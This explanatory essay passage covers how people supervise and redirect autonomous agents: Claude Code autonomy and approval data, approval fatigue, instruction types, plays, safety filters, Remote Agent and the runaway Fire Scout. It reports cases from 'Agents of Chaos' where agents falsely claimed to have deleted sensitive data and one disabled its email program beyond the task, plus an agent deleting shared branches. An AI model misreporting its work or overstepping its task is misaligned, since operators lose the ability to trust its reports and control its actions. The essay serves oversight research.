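In a 2024 rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson pointed to a reanalysis that added two more scenarios, with a statistical power of 0.94 (a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed). The reanalysis still showed no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They defended their awareness measure by arguing that the stuck valve kept causing trouble, so operators were not simply recalling one past event. They also thought the operators might have complained because the new automation was unfamiliar or because they disliked it. Endsley had argued that the crews had no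 competing tasks, and Skraaning and Jamieson replied that faults in the simulator built up in parallel. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which seems fair.

The first objection is less damaging for AI agents than for the lumberjack effect. A stuck valve is an off-plan condition, like a closed bridge on a robot's route. The software worked as designed, but conditions did not match the plan. However, the software had to halt at the stuck valve because the next step in the procedure required it to be shut, and the halt showed the crew that something was wrong. A Waymo car driving between cones at speed gives its remote staff no such sign. The nuclear result is therefore encouraging about agents that halt when they meet unexpected conditions, but probably much less so about agents that carry on.

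Studies of drivers have also had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers looked away from the road far more when automation was on, and others did not. Many experiments stage failures unlike those people meet at work. Skraaning and Jamieson quote the psychologist Shayne Loft, who says that participants usually see a fixed number of random failures and can learn only how often they happen. Loft observed that people in real aviation and defence work learn which circumstances cause trouble and watch more closely then. An operator who knows that a car handles roadworks badly can likewise watch it more closely there.

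### How people watch a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on people supervising language-model agents. The study measured turns in Claude Code, each of which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, too short for Bainbridge's half-hour limit to matter. But the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

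At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

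Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. New users can refuse an action at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are consistent with the data, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91 per cent of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption. The study counted interruptions but not the problems people missed. Interruptions could have risen because people watched more skilfully, because they took on harder tasks, or because more went wrong once they stopped checking each step.

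Step-by-step approval may not have been much of a check. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to a later product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those actions were probably safe, but the company concedes that review can become habitual, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. The February figures also no longer describe current practice, because the announced change starts new users on several subscription plans in a mode with fewer prompts.

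The researchers also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
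| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users changed their goal in only 5 per cent of interruptions. In about a third, the user had a fact or correction that the agent lacked, so the goal was usually the same and the agent's approach was wrong. Another 14 per cent had nothing to do with a failure, because the user was satisfied or preferred to do the next part by hand. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many failures users noticed.

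The study covers one company's agent and one kind of work. Software is unusually easy to supervise, because a user can run it and see whether it works. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where they could. The experienced users were also unusual, because the figures on experience include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

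Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise among the public was measured per turn rather than per session, so the two findings do not conflict. The staff figures suggest that people can intervene less and get better results as an agent improves.

### Agents that stop and ask

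An agent does not get bored, and it may have evidence its operator has not seen, such as a failed test or a missing file. It can therefore be the first to notice a departure from the plan, provided its designers have trained it to treat such a surprise as a reason to stop.

The February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Many retellings instead compare the agent's questions with human interruptions. For example, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, on the blog ai-agent-economy, says Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as humans interrupt it. Anthropic does report that the agent asks more often than people interrupt, but that comparison mixes two kinds of event, and an agent that asked about everything would do very well on it. The comparison between hard and easy tasks is better evidence that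 the agent asks more when it is less certain.

It is still weak evidence. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, ask unnecessary questions, and be influenced by features such as Plan Mode. Hard tasks also involve more choices, so an agent that asked questions at random intervals might well ask more of them on hard tasks. The study does not include a more useful figure, the share of mistakes that the agent flagged beforehand.

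Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and they should hand it over. One agent asked for instructions even though it had been told to act on its own. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents, which had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. The agents ran on the OpenClaw software with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

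The two findings are compatible. Having no next step is effectively a sign to the agent that it needs help, but when it has a plausible but wrong next step, nothing obvious prompts it to stop. This distinction marks the boundary between two levels of autonomy on a scale by the researcher Reuth Mirsky, which Shapira and colleagues use. An agent at the lower level carries out well-defined subtasks. One at the next level also monitors its own limits and starts the handover itself, which requires more than getting stuck and waiting.

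### Reports of work that was not done

An operator who has not been watching may rely on the agent's final report. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email program without properly checking whether the sensitive information was gone. It lost its own access to email and still did not achieve the goal.

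An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. A language-model agent writes its report from the same context it used to choose its actions. Suppose a command to delete a message only hides it from one folder, but the tool returns "success". The agent has no record of a failure, so it reports that it deleted the message. The report and the action rely on the same mistaken information, so an operator learns little from the report about what the action did.

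Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks and reports all of those as done, but also reports 80 per cent of its failures as done. Out of 100 tasks, the operator receives 98 reports of success, of which eight are false. A task reported as done therefore has an 8 ÷ 98, or about 8 per cent, chance of having failed, only slightly below the 10 per cent the operator could have assumed without the report. If a separate check catches nine out of ten false reports and rejects no true ones, the chance of failure among tasks that pass it is 0.8 ÷ 90.8, or about 0.9 per cent.

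A check on whether an action succeeded has to use evidence other than the original report of success. A program can search the mail server for the email, run the tests again from a clean copy, or compare the robot's camera image with the address on the parcel. Asking the agent whether it is sure takes less effort, but the agent may only reread the same report.

*Agents of Chaos* can't show how often agents make false reports. Its researchers were looking for failures, many of them deliberately attacked the agents, and parts of the OpenClaw software were faulty at the time. The cases do show that a completion report can't replace checking the result, at least where a mistake would have serious consequences.

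### Missed problems and needless questions

An agent that asks more often will miss fewer problems, but it takes up more of its operator's time. Suppose it can estimate the probability p that its next step is a mistake, and that its operator always answers correctly. It should then ask whenever

p × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

An agent should be more cautious when a mistake would lose more time. If a question takes two minutes and a mistake takes an hour to repair, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. If the mistake would delete data that took 100 hours to produce, it should ask whenever that chance is above 1 in 3,000.

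The rule assumes that the user reads the question. Consider an invented job with 1,000 sound steps and 10 mistaken ones, where each mistake that gets through wastes 60 minutes. A cautious agent flags nine of the mistakes and 50 sound steps, while a bolder agent flags six mistakes and five sound steps. An attentive user spends two minutes on each question and catches every mistake the agent flags. A user who approves out of habit spends ten seconds on each and catches only three of the nine mistakes the cautious agent flags.

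| Agent and user | Questions | Mistakes that get through | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent, attentive user | 59 | 1 | 178 |
| Bolder agent, attentive user | 11 | 4 | 262 |
| Cautious agent, habitual approver | 59 | 7 | 430 |

The cautious agent is better if its user stays attentive, but staying attentive is harder because the right answer to 50 of its 59 questions is yes. The bolder agent may do better with real people because more than half of its questions are warranted. An operator responsible for several agents will lose attention sooner, since they have to answer every agent's questions.

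Making an agent more or less cautious reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, developers have to make agents better at telling sound steps from mistaken ones, which is harder than training them to ask more questions.

Designers can also have agents ask only before the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking before each of those would mean about eight questions per thousand actions. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the 97 per cent approval rate supports it. The argument is much weaker against requiring approval only for irreversible actions. The software that runs the tools would have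 to enforce that rule, because an agent that has misread the situation may also be wrong about what it can undo.

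## The kinds of instruction an operator can give

An operator who knows that the plan has failed must choose what to tell the agent. Instructions range from those that only supply a fact and leave every decision to the agent to those that take decisions away from it.

Suppose an uncrewed helicopter is flying to collect an injured hiker. Volunteers have reached the hiker and will carry the stretcher to wherever the helicopter lands. The helicopter's planner adds the flying time to the carrying time for each landing site and picks the site with the lowest total, a meadow by the river. Then a volunteer phones the operator to say the meadow is under water.

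| Landing site | Flight (minutes) | Carry (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow by the river | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gravel bank by the river | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Quarry on the hillside | 12 | 25 | 37 |

### Six instructions for one flooded meadow

The operator could supply the missing fact by marking the meadow as flooded. The planner then picks the gravel bank, which may also be under water by the time the helicopter arrives. The new plan is bad even though the fact was true, because the planner cannot represent a river that is still rising.

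The operator could instead state a preference for high ground, which the planner treats as a penalty on riverside sites. With a penalty of 10 minutes, the gravel bank's total rises to 28, which is still lower than the quarry's. The planner switches to the quarry only if the penalty is above 19 minutes, and an operator who can't see the totals can't know this. Preferences are therefore a poor way to prevent something that must not happen.

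A constraint, such as a ban on landing less than 10 metres above the river, leaves only the quarry. This is probably the best single instruction here, because the operator only has to know what makes a site dangerous, not that the quarry exists. But constraints can combine to rule out every site, as they would here if the operator had earlier limited the carry to 20 minutes. A constraint can also outlast its reason and keep the helicopter off the meadow after the water has gone down.

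The operator could edit one step of the plan by ordering a landing at the quarry. This is quick and makes the helicopter's destination predictable, but the operator may not know about a power line that crosses the quarry. Other steps may also depend on the original step, so the volunteers could still be carrying the stretcher towards the meadow.

Changing the goal is a bigger step. The operator could tell the helicopter to drop blankets and a radio, and leave the evacuation to a ground team. To do this, the operator has to judge whether the hiker can wait. The change goes wrong when the new goal omits something the old one implied. For example, the helicopter may drop the blankets and fly home when the operator expected it to keep the hiker in view.

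Finally, the operator could reduce the agent's authority by requiring it to ask before it lands anywhere. (Stopping the agent and taking over are the extreme cases.) Requiring it to ask works only while the operator can answer. If the valley blocks the radio signal, the helicopter may hover until its fuel runs low.

| Instruction | What the operator must know | What the agent must be able to represent |
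|---|---|---|
| Supply a fact | That the agent lacks it | Facts of that kind and their consequences |
| State a preference | Roughly how the agent weighs its options | An adjustable weight or ranking |
| Add a constraint | What makes an outcome unacceptable | A limit that no gain elsewhere can outweigh |
| Edit a step | That the new step will work | Separate steps and the links between them |
| Change the goal | What the mission is for | The goal, separately from the plan that serves it |
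| Reduce authority | Which decisions the agent may get wrong | Classes of decision, and the class its next action belongs to |

The right instruction depends on whether the agent lacks a fact or ranks its options badly, as with the Waymo cars in construction zones. Light instructions seem to be common. In Anthropic's February study, users interrupted Claude Code far more often to supply context or corrections than to change the requirements.

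Miller specifies in *Delegation Architectures* that an agent given a goal should achieve it by any available means, while an agent given a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. In either case, an agent that can't do so should report this to its supervisor. A helicopter given a plan to land at the quarry has therefore done its job once it lands, even if the volunteers can't get the stretcher up the hill.

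### Standing guidance and adjustable autonomy

An operator can also write rules that apply whenever a certain situation comes up. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a language for such rules, which was developed at the research institute SRI. Myers and Morley tried it in TIGER, a prototype that directed simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane.

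Each TIGER agent has a library of plans. When something happens, the agent finds the plans that apply, ranks them and picks one. The operator's rules influence this choice in two ways.

Some rules change how much the agent may decide on its own, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. A permission requirement makes the agent ask before it takes a certain kind of action, such as abandoning a high-priority survey. A consultation requirement gives the operator a choice the agent would otherwise make, such as where to put a staging base. Either requirement can be conditional. One of the paper's examples applies only while the agent is in radio contact, so the helicopter would not hover in the valley waiting for an answer until its fuel ran low.

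Other rules set strategy preferences, such as using helicopters only where trucks will be unable to get through for more than a week. When two rules directly contradict each other, the agent follows the one the operator ranked higher. TIGER could not detect conflicts that appear only later, such as when two individually acceptable plans block each other.

Myers and Morley also wanted constraints on a whole community of agents, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. No single truck can guarantee this, because whether it may leave depends on where the others are. The prototype did not include such constraints, and the paper reports no trial with operators.

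If the operator refuses permission, a TIGER agent tries its next-ranked plan. This is sensible, but it makes a refusal without a reason a weak instruction, because the same objection may apply to the next plan. For example, a helicopter that may not land on the meadow would next propose the gravel bank. The operator would do better to give the reason, if the agent can represent it.

The rules also only choose among plans the agent already has, so the agent can't winch up a stretcher if nobody has written a plan for it. Language-model agents are much less limited because an operator can describe a new method in ordinary words, but ordinary words are easier to misunderstand. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server,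 though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Plays

Writing rules takes time, which an operator may not have in an emergency. A play is a goal, the tasks that serve it and the division of those tasks between people and automation, which an operator can call up together by name. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach names a play and trained players work out the details. In one of Miller's prototypes, an operator could produce a workable plan for several uncrewed aircraft with as few as five selections. The operator could also specify more detail, and the planner would check whether the result was feasible.

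NASA built 13 plays into the ground station that Brandt and colleagues tested with four dispatchers and two pilots. Each participant followed up to 30 simulated aircraft and made about six diversions in each of two 50-minute sessions. Calling the medical emergency play, for example, made the planner give extra weight to arrival time and nearby medical care. In one case it recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer, but its trauma centre was further from the airport.

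In one session, the station also showed the planner's reasoning, let participants adjust its weights, and displayed a checklist of who should do what. All six preferred this version. They also rated their confidence in their diversions higher, at an average of 7.8 out of 9, compared with 6.3 in the other session. However, participants could call plays in both sessions, so these results support the added features but provide little evidence about plays themselves.

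In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that, in the same experiment, workload was lower with the added features, but each change of flight plan took 101 seconds instead of 64. They did not establish whether the extra time led to better diversions. When the emergency was a fire in the lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight on distance. The preset weights evidently did not match their priorities, and they used the play as a starting point. Brandt and colleagues concluded that plays needed branches for different circumstances and a more flexible division of roles.

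A later NASA experiment shows more clearly that having plays available doesn't ensure that operators use them. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), ten drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. The pilots could call plays to return a drone to base, give its route to another drone, or land it at a site chosen in advance. When a battery began to drain too fast, only two pilots called a play, mostly because the others did not notice the problem. Five acted when the weather worsened. With an assistant that reported rising risk and recommended plays, all ten acted in both situations.

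Plays therefore shorten the time to decide and deliver an instruction, but they don't help an operator who hasn't noticed the problem. The assistant's recommendations suited the scripted events, and nine of the ten pilots followed them both times, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would reject a bad recommendation. A flood could easily lead to a bad one. For example, a play that sends the helicopter to its emergency landing site would be dangerous if that site was the meadow.

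The best evidence for plays comes from *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), in which people directed simulated robots playing capture the flag. Plays increased the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent might either attack or defend. People did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, although this slightly increased their workload. These results support giving operators plays for familiar problems and a way to give more detailed orders when no play fits.

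### Preparation before the mission

An operator can make some decisions before there is any time pressure by writing contingency branches. A contingency branch is an instruction that takes effect if a stated condition arises, such as "if the meadow is unusable, land at the quarry." The agent can follow it without radio contact but must be able to detect the condition, and a helicopter's camera may not distinguish brown floodwater from a ploughed field. A team also cannot write a branch for everything. Ten true-or-false conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, so planners have to concentrate on the combinations that are likely or would do the most harm.

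The research organisation MITRE turned ideas like these into requirements that an engineer could put in a specification. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, drew the requirements from earlier research. Several apply directly to the flooded meadow:

- The operator can lock parts of a plan, such as the location of equipment, while the planner changes the rest.
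- The operator can set constraints on one plan or on the whole mission.
- The operator can change the automation's default assumptions and try out "what if" questions.
- The automation leaves some freedom in its first plan, so that it can adapt when requirements or priorities change.

An operator can also set limits on where and how the agent may act. In bounded autonomy, the agent makes its own decisions within these limits, which separate software enforces. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme, STARS, that designed such a system for satellites inspecting other spacecraft. A neural network proposes each action, such as firing a thruster, and a filter checks it against safety constraints, including a minimum separation and a speed limit that falls as the satellite gets closer.

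If the network proposes an action u_des, one version of the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_des‖²

among all actions that satisfy the constraints. It passes a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action, so the satellite can usually continue its mission.

The designers found many more ways to direct the filter than the network. In the prototype interface, an operator can rank the constraints, change their values and switch them on or off. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the network's goals during a mission, but the method wasn't ready. Operators can choose between networks trained beforehand, such as one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive, but after that they have few ways to direct specific actions. Learned policies in general have this problem, and putting a directable filter around one is a good partial solution.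 The filter can keep the satellite from colliding with its target, but it can't make the network inspect the side the operator wants to see.

Networks trained with a filter came to depend on it to get them out of risky situations unless the training score penalised them each time the filter intervened. Hobbs and colleagues left tests of the interface with operators to future work.

Limits can be wrong too, and McDermott and colleagues require automation to let operators exceed normal limits when they judge it necessary. If the hiker is dying and the gravel bank is still dry, the operator should lift the ban on riverside landings. STARS lets operators switch constraints off. The agent should not have that power, because a limit would then fail whenever the agent judged badly.

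Teams can find some of these problems by rehearsing. The STARS team built a laboratory where small drones fly scaled-down versions of satellite trajectories, to test software without launching anything. The helicopter's operators could rehearse more cheaply by marking the meadow as flooded in a simulator. They would see the planner choose the gravel bank and could add the missing constraint before anyone was hurt.

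### Approval points and approval fatigue

The team can add approval points, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before taking a step that can't be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement for software agents in which rules block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The rules classify actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they could do.

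An agent that asks for approval too often can be more dangerous, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which ten are irreversible and one of those ten is a serious mistake. If it asks about only the ten, its user might read 95 per cent of the prompts carefully and so have a 95 per cent chance of catching the mistake. If it asks about all 1,000 and the user carefully reads only one prompt in 20, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

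*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information to decide. It might show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script does to the user's files.

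A high approval rate is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving. It recommends that approval prompts show whether an action is recoverable. It also found that agents could do more than their users had asked while staying within their permissions. An agent with permission to edit a folder, for instance, might make edits there that the user doesn't want.

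An operator can also reduce the number of questions by approving a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this option in both research systems and products. It suits routine work, but the approval covers only the plan the operator read. If the agent replans because the meadow is flooded, it should ask again before taking any irreversible step that was not in the original plan.

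Anthropic instead uses a second AI model to handle many approvals, reviewing the riskier actions before they run. In company tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company says the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything.

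### Whether knowing the subject helps

Most of these instructions require the operator to know something the agent doesn't. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tested whether such knowledge makes a difference, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

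Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. The comparisons in the table adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
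|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The sessions that ran into trouble most resemble the situation of an operator whose agent has gone off plan. Experts recovered more often in these sessions, but most of the overall benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the agent fairly well. Programming as a profession mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for others.

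These results probably overstate the effect of expertise. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user whose session went badly for other reasons might have looked less expert. People also chose their own tasks, and the adjustments can't remove every difference between them. Still, the result makes sense for the flooded valley, where someone who knows how quickly the river rises will think to rule out the gravel bank even if they know nothing about how the planner works.

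## How a command reaches an agent in the middle of its work

An operator's instruction may have to cross millions of kilometres of space or a radio link that drops out, and even one that arrives instantly may wait unread until the agent finishes a long step. If the agent doesn't comply, the operator may not be able to tell whether it ignored the instruction or never received it, but rewording the instruction helps only if the agent received it.

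### Commanding a spacecraft from a distance

In May 1999 Remote Agent became the first AI planner to control a spacecraft, NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Operators sent it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the detailed commands. Its main parts were a planner, an executive that carried out the plan, and a program that diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, 1999).

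*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) reports that the probe was 122 million kilometres away and that radio signals took over 13.5 minutes to make the round trip. Even if an operator replied instantly, the reply would arrive 13.5 minutes after the probe sent its message. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 810 metres in that time. With such a delay, goals and conditional orders work much better than "turn left now". The link also carried only about 1 kilobit per second, so sending the compressed 4.7-megabyte program again would have taken more than ten hours.

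Remote Agent took over on Monday 17 May. The team had a copy of the planner on the ground to help predict what the onboard planner would do, but the two soon diverged because their files of target asteroids differed. The onboard plan was sound. The team then simulated a camera switch stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not given the engine the expected command to stop thrusting. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that the team had prepared a file predicting which commands Remote Agent would issue and when. Without such a list, people can easily overlook a command that never comes. Data from the spacecraft suggested that the plan was stuck but the spacecraft was otherwise healthy.

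The team left the experiment running at first because the probe was in no apparent danger and changing anything might have destroyed evidence of the fault. They sent simple commands to request more information, which the executive could still handle although its plan was stuck. Some of the answers helped the team find the cause. They stopped the experiment late that afternoon, and a back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine shut the engine down. By then the experiment had met about 70 per cent of its test objectives.

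The fault was in the executive, where two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal from the other. Programmers can prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that only one thread may run at a time, but the executive was missing one. The fault had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

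Engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team designed and tested a new six-hour mission overnight, judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur in so short a run, and prepared a procedure in case it did. Remote Agent flew the new mission on Friday. A reading of the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent stopped its engine start-up sequence. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent met the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues note that resending such readings periodically would have prevented the problem.

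New goals were safer than new code because they used software the team had already tested. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The team could spend most of a working day investigating, so a delay of 13.5 minutes made little difference. That delay would have been far too long for the delivery robot, which had 90 seconds before it reached the gap in the bridge. The team could also stop Remote Agent without relying on it to shut itself down, because a separate program carried all its messages to the rest of the spacecraft and could block them.

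### When the link fails

An aircraft that has lost its radio link cannot receive new orders, so its operators have to decide beforehand what it will do. This lost-link behaviour is a contingency branch that takes effect when contact ends. US Air Force rules for the Shadow, an uncrewed aircraft, set out the steps:

- The aircraft waits 15 seconds in case the link returns.
- It then flies directly to a holding point and circles there.
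- If it has no link after an hour, it shuts off its engine and comes down by parachute.

The length of the wait is a compromise. During a 15-second wait, an aircraft flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres without anyone in control, but with a much shorter wait it would abandon its mission at every brief loss of signal. The main benefit of the routine is that air traffic controllers know where the aircraft will go.

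On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal (2010). It should have returned to base, but instead it flew 23 miles north and northwest, into restricted airspace around Washington. Its operators regained control after about 20 minutes by switching to another ground control station.

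By then, the US-Canadian air defence command was about to send F-16 fighters to intercept the helicopter. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, the head of the command, said officers had considered whether to let it run out of fuel or shoot it down, though they were "not close" to shooting (AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010)). The helicopter stayed at least 40 miles from the capital and was transmitting a code signalling to air traffic controllers that it had lost contact.

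The Navy blamed a software fault. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which drew on a report in Aviation Week, a command from the operators apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and made it abandon the routine. That routine is meant to protect the helicopter when operators cannot direct it.

Like the fault in Remote Agent, this one depended on two events happening in an unlucky order, and ordinary testing rarely reveals such faults. Suppose commands arrive at random, about one every ten seconds, and a command causes the fault only if it arrives within a particular hundredth of a second each time contact is lost. About one loss of contact in 1,000 would trigger the fault, so a test programme with 100 losses of contact would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Testers would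 do better to make the two events coincide deliberately in a simulator.

The Register also describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety routine. Its operators could not regain control, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

More recently, in May 2025, over a dozen drone boats in a US Navy exercise did not follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. Idling kept them from wandering off as the Fire Scout had, but a boat without power is a hazard to others, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

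Two accidents that Reuters reported in August 2025 appear to involve a shorter link, between software and machinery on the same boat. In a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's side and flew over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If that is right, a perfect radio link would not have been enough to control the boats, because an order also has to pass from the autonomy software to the engine and steering.

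A second control station saved the Fire Scout, but a vessel far out at sea may not have one within reach. A US carrier strike group first took an uncrewed surface vessel along in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what such vessels would do if they lost the ship controlling them.

### Interrupting a software agent

A message to a software agent usually arrives almost instantly, but the agent may be in the middle of a step. The software that runs the agent can hold the message in a queue until the step ends, or cancel the step so that the agent can respond at once.

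Queuing is simple and lets each step finish, but the wait can be much longer than the average step suggests. If steps have varying lengths L, and the message arrives at a random moment, the average wait is

average of L² ÷ (2 × average of L)

Suppose an agent takes nine 10-second steps for every 600-second step. Its average step lasts 69 seconds, but a message waits about 262 seconds on average because it will probably arrive during a long step. An operator is also more likely to want to interrupt a step that is taking suspiciously long.

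AgentScope, a framework from the Chinese company Alibaba for building language-model agents, uses cancellation. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentScope 1.0*, describe how it works:

1. An outside signal, such as an urgent request from the user, cancels the current operation and pauses the agent's loop of reasoning and action.
2. The agent runs a function for handling interruptions, which the developer can adapt. It might return a short fixed reply or ask the language model to respond to what has just happened.
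3. The agent keeps whatever the step had produced so far, such as half a written answer or the first results from a tool, and adds a note to its memory that the user interrupted it.
4. When the loop resumes, the model reads this record and decides whether to continue, revise its approach or do something else.

Without the note, the model might treat a partial answer as complete, or restart the step without knowing that some of the work had been done. But the record contains only what the tool reported, and the tool may have done more.

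Consider a tool that moves 1,000 files from an old server to a new one. It takes one second per file and deletes each original after copying it. After 599.5 seconds, the operator tells the agent that the files should go to a different server.

| How the software delivers the message | Wait | Where the files are when the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Queues it until the tool finishes | 400.5 seconds | All 1,000 on the wrong server |
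| Cancels the tool at once | Almost none | 599 on the wrong server, 401 on the old one, plus half a copy of file 600 |
| Cancels the tool after the current file | 0.5 seconds | 600 on the wrong server, 400 on the old one |

The half copy is dangerous because it may have the same name as the complete file. If the agent later checks only names, it may conclude that file 600 has already moved and delete the original. The agent's record may also be out of date. If the tool reports its progress every 100 files, the last report will show 500 files moved, and an agent that resumes from there will look for 99 files that are no longer on the old server.

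Cancelling after the current file delays the stop by half a second but avoids leaving a half-copied file. This works only if the tool's developer has built in safe stopping points. A better tool would copy all the files first, check the copies, and only then delete the originals. If it were interrupted during copying, the old server would still be complete, and the agent could delete the copies and start again.

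Cancellation may also fail to reach everything the agent has started. If the agent has asked another computer to do something, that computer may keep working after the agent's wait for the answer is cancelled. AgentScope agents can run several tools at once, so an interruption can come when each tool is at a different stage.

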